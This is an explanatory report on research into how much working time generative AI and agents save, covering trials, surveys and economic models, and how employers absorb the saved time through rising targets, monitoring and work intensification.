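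METR (2026) also surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand but doesn't matter much to the project. If the researcher wouldn't have built the dashboard without AI, building it faster doesn't shorten their working week.

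Programmers' output has risen a great deal since. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the code is as good as before, this implies that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at contributions to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. These figures measure output, and programmers who produce more code may well be working as long as ever.

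### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. A press release or a reply to a customer is short, and the person can judge it by reading it. The software projects in METR's first trial averaged more than a million lines of code, and a change in one place could break something elsewhere. Becker and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which AI made programmers 56% faster. Those programmers had to write a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of the model's training material.

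The time saved also depends on the worker's skill. A new support agent can learn from a suggested reply, but someone who has maintained the same program for five years often knows what to write before the model has finished. In METR's first trial, AI slowed programmers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. This comparison involved few tasks, so it is only suggestive, but it is consistent with Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's finding that less experienced agents gained more. It is unclear whether the same pattern holds for drudgery. The clerk already knows what to write in the missing-receipt letter, but a model could still save her the time it takes to type it.

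The overhead also depends on the standard the work must meet. The programmers knew that colleagues would review their code and wouldn't accept poor work, so they had to correct what the model wrote. An employee who sends off a draft unread will save more time, unless somebody later finds a mistake that has to be fixed.

Finally, the programmers in the 2025 trial mostly used models from before the middle of that year, and METR's researchers think AI was probably saving programmers more time by early 2026. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026, but the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a reason for caution about surveys that rely on people's own estimates.

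### Rework

Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, surveyed more than 3,000 employees in November 2025, half of them in leadership roles. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AI speeds up work but fails to deliver real business value*, 85% said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, but only 14% said they consistently got clear, positive results from it. Workday's summary says nearly 40% of the value was lost to "rework and misalignment", while The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* describes the loss as nearly 40% of the time saved.

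These claims differ because an hour of rework can cost a firm more or less than an hour of saved time is worth. If the loss is in time, someone who saves seven hours would keep a little over four. The administrator loses a similar share of her gross saving, 37.5%, but that includes time spent writing instructions as well as rework. Workday's figure also relies on people's own estimates, and the company has a commercial interest in how firms manage their staff and software.

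Someone who never used the model can also end up doing the rework. The Next Web cites researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp, who use the word "workslop" for AI-generated material that looks polished but lacks substance. They estimate that 40% of US workers received some in a recent month. If an employee saves an hour on a report and three colleagues each spend 20 minutes working out what it means, the firm has saved no time, though the employee would truthfully report saving an hour.

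### When an agent takes the whole task

An agent that does a whole task can save a person nearly all the time they used to spend on it, but they may have to do it by hand if the result isn't good enough.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested how often AI agents succeed at whole projects. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including product designs, animated videos, architectural plans and data analysis. Each project had taken the freelancer 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Each agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

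In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that freelancers could work 41.3% fewer hours, because a two-hour project counts as much as a hundred-hour one. The score also leaves out the time a client spends writing the brief and gathering the files. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, which fills much of an office week. Most of the projects are nothing like form-filling, and models may do better on routine office work. Mazeika and colleagues cite research that found models close to human level on some writing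 and administrative tasks.

The time saved also depends on how long it takes to find out whether the agent has succeeded. Suppose a task takes H hours by hand, the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person spends k hours instructing it and checking the result. If a failed attempt is useless and the person has to start again, the average saving per task is

p × H − k.

The agent saves time on average only if its success rate, p, is greater than k / H, where k is the time a person spends instructing and checking it and H is the time the project would take without it. For a project of 11.5 hours that takes one hour to instruct and check, the agent has to succeed more than about 9% of the time. At the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, using it would waste about 43 minutes per project on average. At 41.3%, it would save about three hours and 45 minutes, or about a third of the project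 time.

A short task needs a far more reliable agent than a long one. If a person can write a letter in ten minutes, and instructing an agent and checking its draft takes four, the agent has to succeed 40% of the time to break even. At 90%, it would save an average of five minutes per letter. An office that gives an agent many small tasks can therefore save less time than the agent's success rate suggests, unless people can check the work quickly or in batches.

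### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Once agents produce work faster than people can review it, checking limits how much time is saved. If each task needs 15 minutes of a person's time for instructions and checking, that person can handle at most 32 tasks in an eight-hour day, even with a faster model. If there are only 20 tasks to do, the day could end after five hours, but shortening it further would require reducing the time a person spends on each task.

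Running several agents at once reduces only the time a person spends waiting for them. Among the seven METR staff, the person with the largest time savings averaged more than two main agents working at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR could not establish that running more agents caused the larger savings, and some of the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

Code review seems to have become a problem in software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for tracking engineering work. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The data don't come from an experiment, so other changes in the firms may have contributed.

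Automatic tests can catch some mistakes before a person looks at the work. But METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed the tests in one common benchmark. A test might show that a program gives the right answer but not whether other people can understand or maintain it.

One AI model could also check another's work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. For two newer models, it gave success rates 2.3 and 2.9 times as high as human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a checker could only discover by opening the 3D file. AI critics were more useful during the work, when they pointed out faults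 for the agent to fix before a person saw the result.

More reliable models don't automatically reduce the time spent checking. A clerk who reads all 100 letters in a batch, at two minutes each, spends 200 minutes whether ten contain mistakes or one does. She saves time when she can trust the model enough to read only a sample.

Suppose she reads ten of 100 letters, chosen at random, which takes 20 minutes, and each mistake she misses takes 30 minutes to fix later. If one of the 100 letters is wrong, she can expect to spend about 47 minutes, far less than the 200 minutes it would take to read all 100. If ten are wrong, she can expect to spend about 290 minutes and would do better to read them all. If a mistake could wrongly deny someone an insurance payment, even one in 100 may be too many, and she would still have to read every letter.

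## How much time workers save and what they do with it

Researchers have questioned workers and examined software logs and payroll records to find out how much time AI saves in an ordinary working week, because trials of single tasks can't show this.

Bick, Blandin and Deming have published quarterly American figures since late 2024 in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, and the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) describes the first results. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports a similar survey in South Korea. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a Danish survey to official records of pay and hours. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American workers for Northeastern University. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025)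 reports a randomised trial of Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and writing software.

| Source | Country | Date of data | Sample | Who counts as a user | Saving among users | Saving across everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis Fed | United States | November 2024 | Workers aged 18–64 | Used AI for work last week | 5.4% of hours | 1.4% of hours |
| Bick and colleagues | United States | Second quarter of 2026 | Workers aged 18–64 | Used AI for work last week | About 5.5% of hours (calculated below) | 2.2% of hours |
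| Suh and Oh | South Korea | May–June 2025 | 5,512 workers | Used AI for work last week | 3.8% of hours | 1.4% of hours |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark | Late 2024 | 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations | Has used a chatbot at work | No fall in recorded hours; effects above 2% ruled out | – |
| Lazer and colleagues | United States | June–August 2026 | 20,275 workers | Uses AI for work at least monthly | 73% save an hour or more a week | 33% save an hour or more a week |
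| *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* | Several, mostly the US and Europe | 2023–24 | 7,137 office workers at 66 firms | Used Copilot during the trial | 2 hours a week on email | 1.3 hours a week on email, for everyone given access |

### About 50 minutes a week

The American survey asks people who used AI for their job last week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. In principle the answers give the net time saving, since the hours people worked already include prompting and checking. In November 2024, users reported saving an average of 5.4% of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, counting non-users as saving nothing, the average was 1.4%. This wider average had risen to 2.17% by the second quarter of 2026, or about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week.

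Most of that rise came from new users. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share of employed adults who used AI for work in the past week at 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 and 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing 2.17% by 39.2% gives a saving of about 5.5% per user, hardly more than in 2024. The comparison is rough, because the economists revised their 2024 results after changing the order of the questions. Still, the change is surprisingly small given how much the models improved over that period.

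The survey question may explain it, because the list of answers stops at "more than four hours". In November 2024 about a fifth of users said they saved four hours or more, and the published average is close to the result of counting each of them as saving exactly four. Someone whose saving has since grown from five hours to 15 would still choose the same answer. The series can track the spread of AI, but it will leave out much of the growth in savings among the heaviest users.

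The figures also depend on people's estimates of their own speed, which can be wrong. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Software logs don't depend on these estimates.

### The Copilot trial

When Microsoft began selling Copilot in late 2023, large firms could buy only a few licences. Firms in a six-month trial used a lottery to choose which suitable office workers got one, and Microsoft's software recorded when people opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents. In the last three months, the 80% of licence-holders who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email.

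*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same trial by Microsoft researchers, found that licence-holders spent only 12 fewer minutes a week reading email, and that those who used Copilot regularly saved about half an hour. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* puts the average saving for all licence-holders at 1.3 hours a week, more than six times the 12 minutes in the earlier analysis.

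Dillon and colleagues timed only reading, whereas the later analysis timed whole email sessions, including writing and the gaps between messages. A session ends only when someone has gone 15 minutes without opening another email, so a clerk who opens one message every ten minutes from nine until noon is recorded as spending three hours on email. If she answers them all together at eleven, her recorded email time falls by far more than the time she actually spends on it. Workers with Copilot grouped their email into fewer sessions, so the true saving per licence is probably between 12 minutes and 1.3 hours.

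The trial also found that people with licences worked less in the evenings and at weekends. Before it began, people spent an average of 2.2 hours a week on email outside their regular hours. This fell by about 18 minutes for all licence-holders and by about 50 minutes for regular users. These reductions are small, but they are good evidence that AI has given some people time off, because licences were assigned by lottery and the time was taken from a log rather than from anyone's memory.

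It is harder to tell what workers did with the time they saved during office hours. Licence-holders answered about as many email conversations as before, and there was no clear change in the number or mix of their tasks. They gained about 1.4 hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email, but the email logs don't show whether they spent that time working.

Time in meetings didn't fall, although workers used Copilot there more than anywhere else. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* suggests this is because most of their colleagues didn't have it. An employee can change how she handles her own email, but she can't shorten a meeting unless everyone else in it agrees. Even in the teams with the most licences, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had one, so the trial couldn't test what happens when a whole office changes its habits. It also tested an early assistant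 that mainly summarised and drafted, and agents can now do much more.

### On-the-job leisure in Korea

Suh and Oh, economists at South Korea's central bank, studied whether saved time becomes extra output or idle time. They asked people to choose their main tasks from a list for their occupation and to say how AI had changed the weekly time each one took. They also asked for total hours at work and for hours of active work, excluding breaks and idle time. Finally, they asked people to rate their current output relative to a pre-AI level of 100.

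The 37.4% of the workforce who had used AI in the previous week said it cut their working time by 3.8% on average. About half of them saved almost nothing, while a small group saved more than 20% and a few lost time. A single task typically accounted for about 70% of a user's saving. Data analysis and problem-solving took 11.8% less time, the largest reduction for any task. People with less experience tended to save more.

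The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that output rose in perfect step with time saved. The share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gains mainly as leisure on the job and that official productivity figures may miss much of the benefit.

The figures suggest that leisure accounts for only about a third of the time saved. In a 40-hour week, the 1.3-point rise in measured leisure is about half an hour, while a 3.8% saving is up to an hour and a half. The rest may have gone to other tasks or shorter days, or some respondents may have given inconsistent answers.

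People who saved time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even after Suh and Oh allowed for changes in output. But the link is weak. A time saving of 3.8% goes with a rise in satisfaction of about 0.15 on a scale from −5 to 5.

### Could noisy answers produce the near-zero correlation?

Random errors in survey answers push a correlation towards zero. If only half of the variation in each set of answers reflects real differences between people, a true correlation of 0.4 will show up as 0.2. The answers would have to be far noisier to reduce it to the measured 0.008. With about 1,800 users, chance could move the measured correlation by roughly 0.05 in either direction. Even allowing for that, about 87% of the variation in each set of answers would have to be noise to hide a true correlation of 0.4. Noise could hide a true correlation of 0.1 much more easily.

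Strangely, 36.1% of users said they produced less than before they had AI. Suh and Oh attribute this to people still learning to use AI, and 40.4% of those reporting a drop did say they weren't used to it yet. But the question asked about "your individual output volume", so some people may have left out what the model produced for them.

Other errors would have the opposite effect. AI enthusiasts might exaggerate both the time it saves and the output it adds, which would create a positive correlation where none existed. Workers' answers about time saved do follow a sensible pattern, with large savings in data analysis and coding and small ones in manual work, so they aren't pure noise.

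A bigger difficulty is that workers can use the same gain either to save time or to produce more. Take three insurance clerks who each used to settle 80 claims in 40 hours. With a language model, the first settles 80 in 35 hours and reports a time saving of 12.5% with no change in output. The second settles 91 in 40 hours and reports no time saving and 14% more output. The third gains nothing from the model. The correlation across the three is −0.5, although the first two both gained and all three reported accurately. A correlation near zero suggests that people who report saving a lot of time aren't, on the whole, also the ones producing more, but it doesn't show that AI left output unchanged.

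### Why recorded hours stayed flat in Denmark

In November and December 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including office clerks, accountants, teachers and software developers. Statistics Denmark then linked the 25,000 replies to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation, so the researchers could check what workers told them.

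Humlum and Vestergaard found that using AI chatbots had no effect on workers' pay or hours two years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%, which for hours is 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. They used difference-in-differences to compare how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and similar non-users after ChatGPT's release. Users already earned more before the release, so a simple comparison of pay would have credited AI with the existing gap.

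Daily users showed no effect either, nor did people who reported large benefits. If many people had used an hour saved each day to shorten their paid week, the records would clearly show them working about five fewer paid hours a week. Most workers in these occupations negotiate with their employers every year, so they had chances to ask for shorter hours. Very few Danish users can have turned their saved time into a shorter paid week by the end of 2024.

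People may still have worked less without the change appearing in payroll records, which miss both idle time and unpaid overtime. The drop in evening email time in the Copilot trial, for example, wouldn't show up there. A salaried clerk who finishes early also has little reason to cut her paid hours from 40 to 35, since she might lose an eighth of her salary. And when a saving of 12 minutes a week is spread over dozens of emails, workers have no obvious point at which to go home early.

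When Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish users what they did with the time they saved, 85% said they spent it on other work tasks, about 30% said they did more of the same task, and fewer than 10% mentioned extra breaks or leisure. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some people gave more than one answer. They are shares of people rather than hours, so they don't show how much of the saved time went to each use. A clerk who spends most of her saved time on other tasks and a little on a coffee break might mention only the tasks.

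Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did not. More than a third of the new tasks involved checking the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Chatbots also made work for people who didn't use them. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from watching for and responding to students' use of it.

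The Danish answers suggest much less on-the-job leisure than the Korean ones. The difference may be real, since the Danish survey covered only highly exposed occupations and the two countries' workplaces differ, but the questions also differed. Danes had to say outright that they spent saved time on leisure, in a survey that their national statistics office sent to their official digital mailbox. Suh and Oh inferred leisure from separate questions about time at work and time spent working, which are less embarrassing to answer. Most of the time saved on the job probably went into other work in both countries, but on-the-job leisure may be more common than the Danish figure suggests.

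### Half the saved hours go to 8% of workers

AI also saves some workers much more time than others, which averages don't show. Of every 100 workers in the Northeastern survey, 55 didn't use AI regularly for work, 12 used it but saved less than an hour a week, 24 saved at least one hour but less than eight, and nine saved eight hours or more. Lazer and colleagues calculate that 8% of workers get half of the hours saved.

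Even if everyone in the last two groups saved the minimum, the average would be 58 minutes for each worker in the survey, compared with 52 minutes in the American quarterly series. The true average must be higher than 58. One reason for the gap is probably that the quarterly series counts at most four hours. But the Northeastern respondents came from online panels rather than a random sample of Americans, and their answers are also self-reports, so the difference does not reliably measure what the quarterly series misses.

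Workers with more education and income are much more likely to save time. In the Northeastern survey, 59% of workers with a graduate degree saved at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of those who had only finished high school. The share was 54% in households earning $100,000 or more and 19% in those earning less than $50,000. By industry, it was 74% in information technology and 26% in health care and social assistance. The time American managers saved rose from 2.5% of their hours in late 2024 to 3.5% in early 2026, well above the average for all workers, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

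People whose jobs involve a lot of drudgery often use AI less than its abilities would suggest. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares the share of people in each occupation who use AI with the share predicted by a measure of AI exposure. Among clerks who process insurance claims and policies, 34% used AI, compared with a predicted 61%. Among data entry workers, 27% used it, compared with a predicted 56%. Bick and colleagues think that standardised procedures, compliance rules and confidential data may hold these workers back, along with weaker technical skills or little incentive to try.

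People doing the same work also differ greatly in how much they use AI. The task explains only about 11% of the variation in whether someone uses AI for it. Including who the person is raises this to 44%, because some people use AI for nearly everything and others for almost nothing. Experience seems to matter, since among current users in the same occupation, those who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more of their tasks. If this is because people learn by using AI, the gap between colleagues could narrow with time.

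Uneven time savings make a shorter week harder to organise. Suppose one clerk in an office of ten saves eight hours a week and the other nine save nothing, so the average saving is 48 minutes. If the employer gives everyone 48 minutes off, nine clerks still have 40 hours of work to do in 39 hours and 12 minutes. They can finish only if the tenth takes over some of their work, but she might reasonably want the whole day off. To shorten everyone's week, the office has to redistribute the work or help the other nine use AI as well as she does.

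### Why some surveys report a full day a week

Headlines about AI saving people a whole day a week are usually based on surveys by software vendors or consultancies. Their figures can be much higher than those of Bick and colleagues without being fabricated.

Much of the difference comes from who was surveyed. In the autumn of 2025, Section, a company that measures how well businesses use AI, surveyed 5,000 knowledge workers at companies with at least 1,000 employees in Britain, Canada and the United States. That left out small firms and people such as cleaners and drivers. Even so, 68% of the employees who used AI saved four hours or less, according to EMARKETER's *Most employees using AI are saving less than half a workday*. Goldman Sachs estimated that workers using AI at businesses saved up to an hour a day, Fortune (2026) reported, but fewer than 19% of American establishments had adopted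 AI at the time.

If a survey asks only how many hours AI saves, people may report the gross saving. A few very large answers can also raise the average, particularly when the survey sets no upper limit. Vendors and consultancies that sell AI or advice on using it have little reason to choose a more cautious method.

Suppose a survey of AI users in large offices finds that they save an average of eight hours a week. If that figure is gross and they spend 37.5% of the saved time on instructions and checking, like the administrator in the earlier example, the net saving is five hours. If these users make up a fifth of all workers and nobody else saves any time, the average across the workforce is one hour, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week. The headline figure of a day a week and an economist's estimate of about 2% could therefore both describe the same country.

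### When everyone in the office uses AI

How much leisure workers take on the job depends partly on what their managers know. When the St. Louis Fed described its first results in early 2025, many people were using AI informally and few firms had officially adopted it, so workers could often keep the time they saved.

Keeping the saved time becomes harder once AI is common in a workplace. In the Northeastern survey, 66% of workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI also said their employer had expected more work from them since it became available, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people used it. If only one clerk uses a model, her manager may still think a medical report takes an hour to summarise, but a manager whose whole team uses one will probably know it takes less time.

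The survey can't establish that widespread use caused the higher expectations. Demanding employers may push everyone to use AI, and technology companies may have both heavy use and ambitious targets for other reasons. Workers may also blame AI for pressure that comes from a weak market or a new boss. Whatever the cause, workers most often report higher expectations from their employers where AI use is most widespread, which is also where there could be the most saved time to share.

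## How employers absorb the saved time

Even a clerk whose manager hasn't noticed her five saved hours will usually stay at her desk until the end of the day.

### Why finishing early rarely means going home

Employers pay salaried staff to be available as well as to finish tasks. An insurance clerk may settle her last claim at three o'clock, but a customer could still ring at half past four about a flooded kitchen, and her employer wants somebody there to answer. A lot of office work can't be scheduled. Microsoft found that 57% of meetings are calls without a calendar invitation. A language model can speed up the clerk's forms without changing the hours when customers and colleagues want to reach her.

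Saved time also disappears when a manager raises targets. If the clerk's manager sees that she now needs only 35 hours for her usual 80 claims and asks for 91, she is back to 40 hours. If the manager instead bases the target on the fastest person in the team, who settles 100 claims a week, the clerk would need almost 44 hours, which is longer than her week before she had the tool. In the Northeastern survey, 8% of workers got half of the hours saved, so a target based on the best users could be out of reach for most of a team.

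Economists call this kind of rising target the ratchet effect. It gives workers good reason to hide the time they save, which may help explain why some South Korean workers spent theirs on leisure at work.

Competition between colleagues can have the same result even if no manager orders it. Suppose the clerk and her seven colleagues all want the same promotion, and the manager will give it to whoever settles the most claims. Each of them improves their own chances by spending the saved hours on more claims, whatever the others do. If all eight do it, nobody's chances improve and everyone has given up five hours. They would be better off agreeing to leave at noon on Fridays, but anyone who broke the agreement would probably get the promotion.

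Polls suggest many employers raise their expectations. In October 2026 Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs. According to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026), 46% of those who used AI said they had to handle more after starting to use it, and 26% put saved time into extra work. The poll can't show how much longer or harder anyone worked as a result.

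### A model of the employer and the worker

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, offer a theory of why AI might lengthen the working day and test it on American time diaries. They start from a well-known economic model, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1987, of an employer who can't see exactly how hard an employee works. The employer sees only output, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and so pays a fixed sum plus a share of output:

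pay = α + βX.

Here X is output, α is the fixed sum and β is the worker's share of each extra unit. Few office workers have a contract like this, but a bonus or the hope of promotion works in a similar way. In a simple version of the model, the worker chooses

effort = β × p / c,

where p is how much a unit of effort produces and c is how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant. Jiang and colleagues use hours of work as their measure of effort.

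AI can raise p. If the clerk settles more claims in an hour, an extra hour earns her a bigger bonus, so she has more reason to work it. With β and c unchanged, a 10% rise in p leads to 10% more effort, so output rises by 21% and she has less free time. This happens only if AI complements her by making her own effort more productive. If AI does the task in her place, an hour of her effort adds less and the model predicts shorter hours. This may be true of a lot of mental drudgery. Jiang and colleagues list data entry workers and bank tellers among the occupations that AI could affect strongly but would complement little.

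AI can also make effort easier to observe. The clerk might settle few claims in a week because she was slacking or because the claims were difficult. If her employer can't tell which, tying her pay closely to output would mostly punish her for bad luck, so the employer keeps β small. Software that can tell a lazy week from a hard one lets the employer raise β, and she works longer even if AI hasn't made her faster. Self-employed people have no employer to monitor them, so this software shouldn't change their hours.

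The third influence is how much of the gain workers receive. People tend to take more free time as they get richer, which economists call the income effect. The 1987 model leaves this out, but Jiang and colleagues add it in a more general version. Workers who capture much of the gain from AI can afford to insist on shorter hours. If the gain goes to shareholders or customers, workers have little extra income to give up for free time, and the pressure to work longer outweighs the income effect.

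### 3.75 extra hours a week

The diaries come from the American Time Use Survey, in which people report everything they did the previous day in 15-minute steps. Jiang and colleagues used diaries from 124,385 people aged 16 to 65 between 2004 and 2023, leaving out the technology industry. They multiplied each person's working time that day by seven to get weekly hours.

Jiang and colleagues studied the effect of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 by comparing 8,148 diaries from 2022 and 2023 using difference-in-differences. They took their measure of AI exposure from earlier research by Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues, who used a language model to assess which tasks in each occupation people could do better with ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues then ranked occupations by exposure. After ChatGPT's release, moving from a quarter to three-quarters of the way up the ranking was associated with 3.75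 more hours of work a week and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure. The increase in work is almost 11% of the sample average of 35.2 hours.

To cover the full two decades, they used patents to build a different measure. They took the most-cited 1% of AI patents from each year, about 9,000 in all, and used one of OpenAI's GPT models to score how closely each patent matched each occupation's tasks. Operations research analysts scored near the top, and dancers, barbers and meat packers near the bottom.

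The table shows the change in weekly hours that went with an interquartile rise in each measure.

| What the researchers compared | Years | Extra hours of work a week |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to ChatGPT, before and after its release | 2022–23 | 3.75 |
| Exposure to AI patents, across occupations | 2004–23 | 2.25 |
| Exposure to AI patents, within each occupation over time | 2004–23 | 1.15 |
| How far AI patents complement an occupation, across occupations | 2004–23 | 2.8 |

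Analysts may work longer than barbers for many reasons unrelated to AI, so the 1.15-hour figure is more convincing than the 2.25-hour one. The effect of complementary patents fits the model, since hours were longest where AI seemed to make people's own effort more productive. Hourly wages were higher there too.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether people were working longer because they had taken over the work of dismissed coworkers. They found no clear link between AI exposure and employment, so this is unlikely to explain the longer hours, at least up to 2023.

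### Monitoring, and what "competitive" means

Many employers began using AI to monitor staff when the pandemic sent people home in 2020. Jiang and colleagues had a GPT model rate how much AI could improve monitoring in 65 occupations that can be done from home. After 2020, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this rating was associated with 2.2 more hours of work a week. Software used to direct or evaluate workers had a clear effect on hours, but the evidence was too uncertain to show whether software used to discipline or reward them did too.

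There was no effect among the self-employed, as the model predicts. This makes the result more persuasive, because if the longer hours came from time saved on commuting, the self-employed should have worked longer too. But only about a tenth of the people surveyed were self-employed, and the rating measures whether AI could monitor an occupation, not whether any employer had installed it.

Employees seem to dislike the monitoring. In reviews on the website Glassdoor, people in occupations more exposed to AI complained more often about surveillance and gave their employers lower ratings. Overall ratings fell by only 0.026 points on a five-point scale when exposure rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

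Jiang and colleagues report in their December 2025 abstract that the working day grew most in "competitive labor and product markets". They use "competitive" for labour markets where workers have little bargaining power, as they spelled out in the abstract of an August 2025 draft. The result is easy to misread because economists usually call a labour market competitive when many employers compete for staff, which helps workers.

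Hours rose less where employers competed for staff. The rise associated with complementary AI was 0.75 hours smaller in the places and occupations least dominated by a few large employers, though the evidence for this is weak. It was 2.9 hours smaller where vacancies were most plentiful relative to the number of workers. The average rise was 2.8 hours, so employers who were short of staff may hardly have lengthened the week at all.

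In competitive product markets, firms sell much the same thing as their rivals, so they have to pass gains on to customers and have less left to share with staff. Where firms had more power over prices, the increase in working hours was smaller by 0.6 or 1.55 hours, depending on the measure of that power. Only the larger difference was statistically significant.

### Is the effect too large to believe?

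Each person filled in a diary for just one day. A diary kept on a Sunday will often show no work, and one from a busy Tuesday will suggest a 70-hour week. These errors average out in a large sample, but even with 8,148 diaries, plausible values for the ChatGPT effect range from about 0.9 to 6.6 hours a week. Estimates for smaller groups are less precise. Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI didn't add to people's hours in occupations where they already worked at least 45 hours a week, but this result is based on 925 diaries, which is too few to rule out a rise of 15 hours.

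The survey also samples different people each year, so it can't track individual workers from before ChatGPT to after it. Respondents without jobs counted as working zero hours, so average hours could rise because more people were in work. Dropping unemployed people from the patent analysis made little difference to the result.

A bigger problem is that the researchers measured exposure to AI and didn't know who used it. Even in 2024, fewer than three in ten employed Americans used AI for work in a given week. Suppose that in 2023 the share of users was 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones. If only users changed their hours, each of those additional users would have needed to work 15 more hours a week to raise the average by 3.75 hours. The effect could be real without such an implausibly large increase if employers also expected more from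 people who didn't use AI, but that would have had to happen within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

Other changes, such as employers calling staff back to the office, could have affected office workers' hours in 2023. Jiang and colleagues controlled for changes that affected a whole industry or state, but not for changes that affected, say, an insurer's analysts more than its security guards. The link between patent exposure and long hours was already stronger in 2014–23 than in the decade before, so part of the rise in 2023 may reflect an older trend.

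The estimate is hard to reconcile with the Danish payroll records, which ruled out average effects above 2%, but differences between the two studies narrow the gap. Unlike payroll records, diaries include unpaid evening work. The Danish researchers compared users with similar non-users, so they could have missed higher expectations that applied to both groups. Most of the Danish workers also negotiated with their employers every year, and the model predicts a smaller effect for workers with bargaining power.

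Still, only a lot of unpaid overtime could hide an effect more than five times the Danish limit. In the Copilot trial, people with AI spent less time on email in the evenings and at weekends. AI may have lengthened the day for some exposed workers by the end of 2023, but the estimate of 3.75 hours a week is probably far too high. The diaries also end before agents became common, so they don't cover how people work with the AI of late 2026.

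### Eight months inside one company

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the business school at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how AI changed people's workdays at an American technology company with about 200 employees. Ye regularly observed work there for eight months, sat in on meetings and interviewed more than 40 people in different departments. Ye told Counts, a writer for the business school, that they hadn't set out to test whether AI increases or reduces work.

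They found that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Employees attempted work that had previously belonged to a colleague or that nobody would have tried. They sent prompts at lunch, just before meetings and in the evening, when an idea came to them. They also worked on several tasks at once, leaving AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting, and some ran several agents at the same time.

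Employers absorb the saved time mostly by intensifying work, and statistics on hours would miss much of this. An employee who used to stare out of the window for ten minutes before a meeting and now writes prompts works the same recorded hours with one less break.

These employees worked more voluntarily because the work felt good at the time. They described momentum and a sense that they could do more. Looking back over a longer period, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. Ye thinks this voluntary effort can turn into an obligation when the extra output becomes the normal standard and people have to do still more to exceed it. Ye warns that constant switching and too little rest may eventually lead to worse judgement and more mistakes.

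The study is good evidence that people will fill saved time with work even when their employer hasn't raised a target, but much weaker evidence of how common this is. A small technology company with wide access to AI probably employs many people who enjoy trying new tools. It can also always find another feature to build, whereas the insurance clerk can settle only the claims that come in. The researchers also had no similar company without AI to compare it with, so they can't rule out that a growing business or a demanding year made everyone busier.

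### The 90-minute claim

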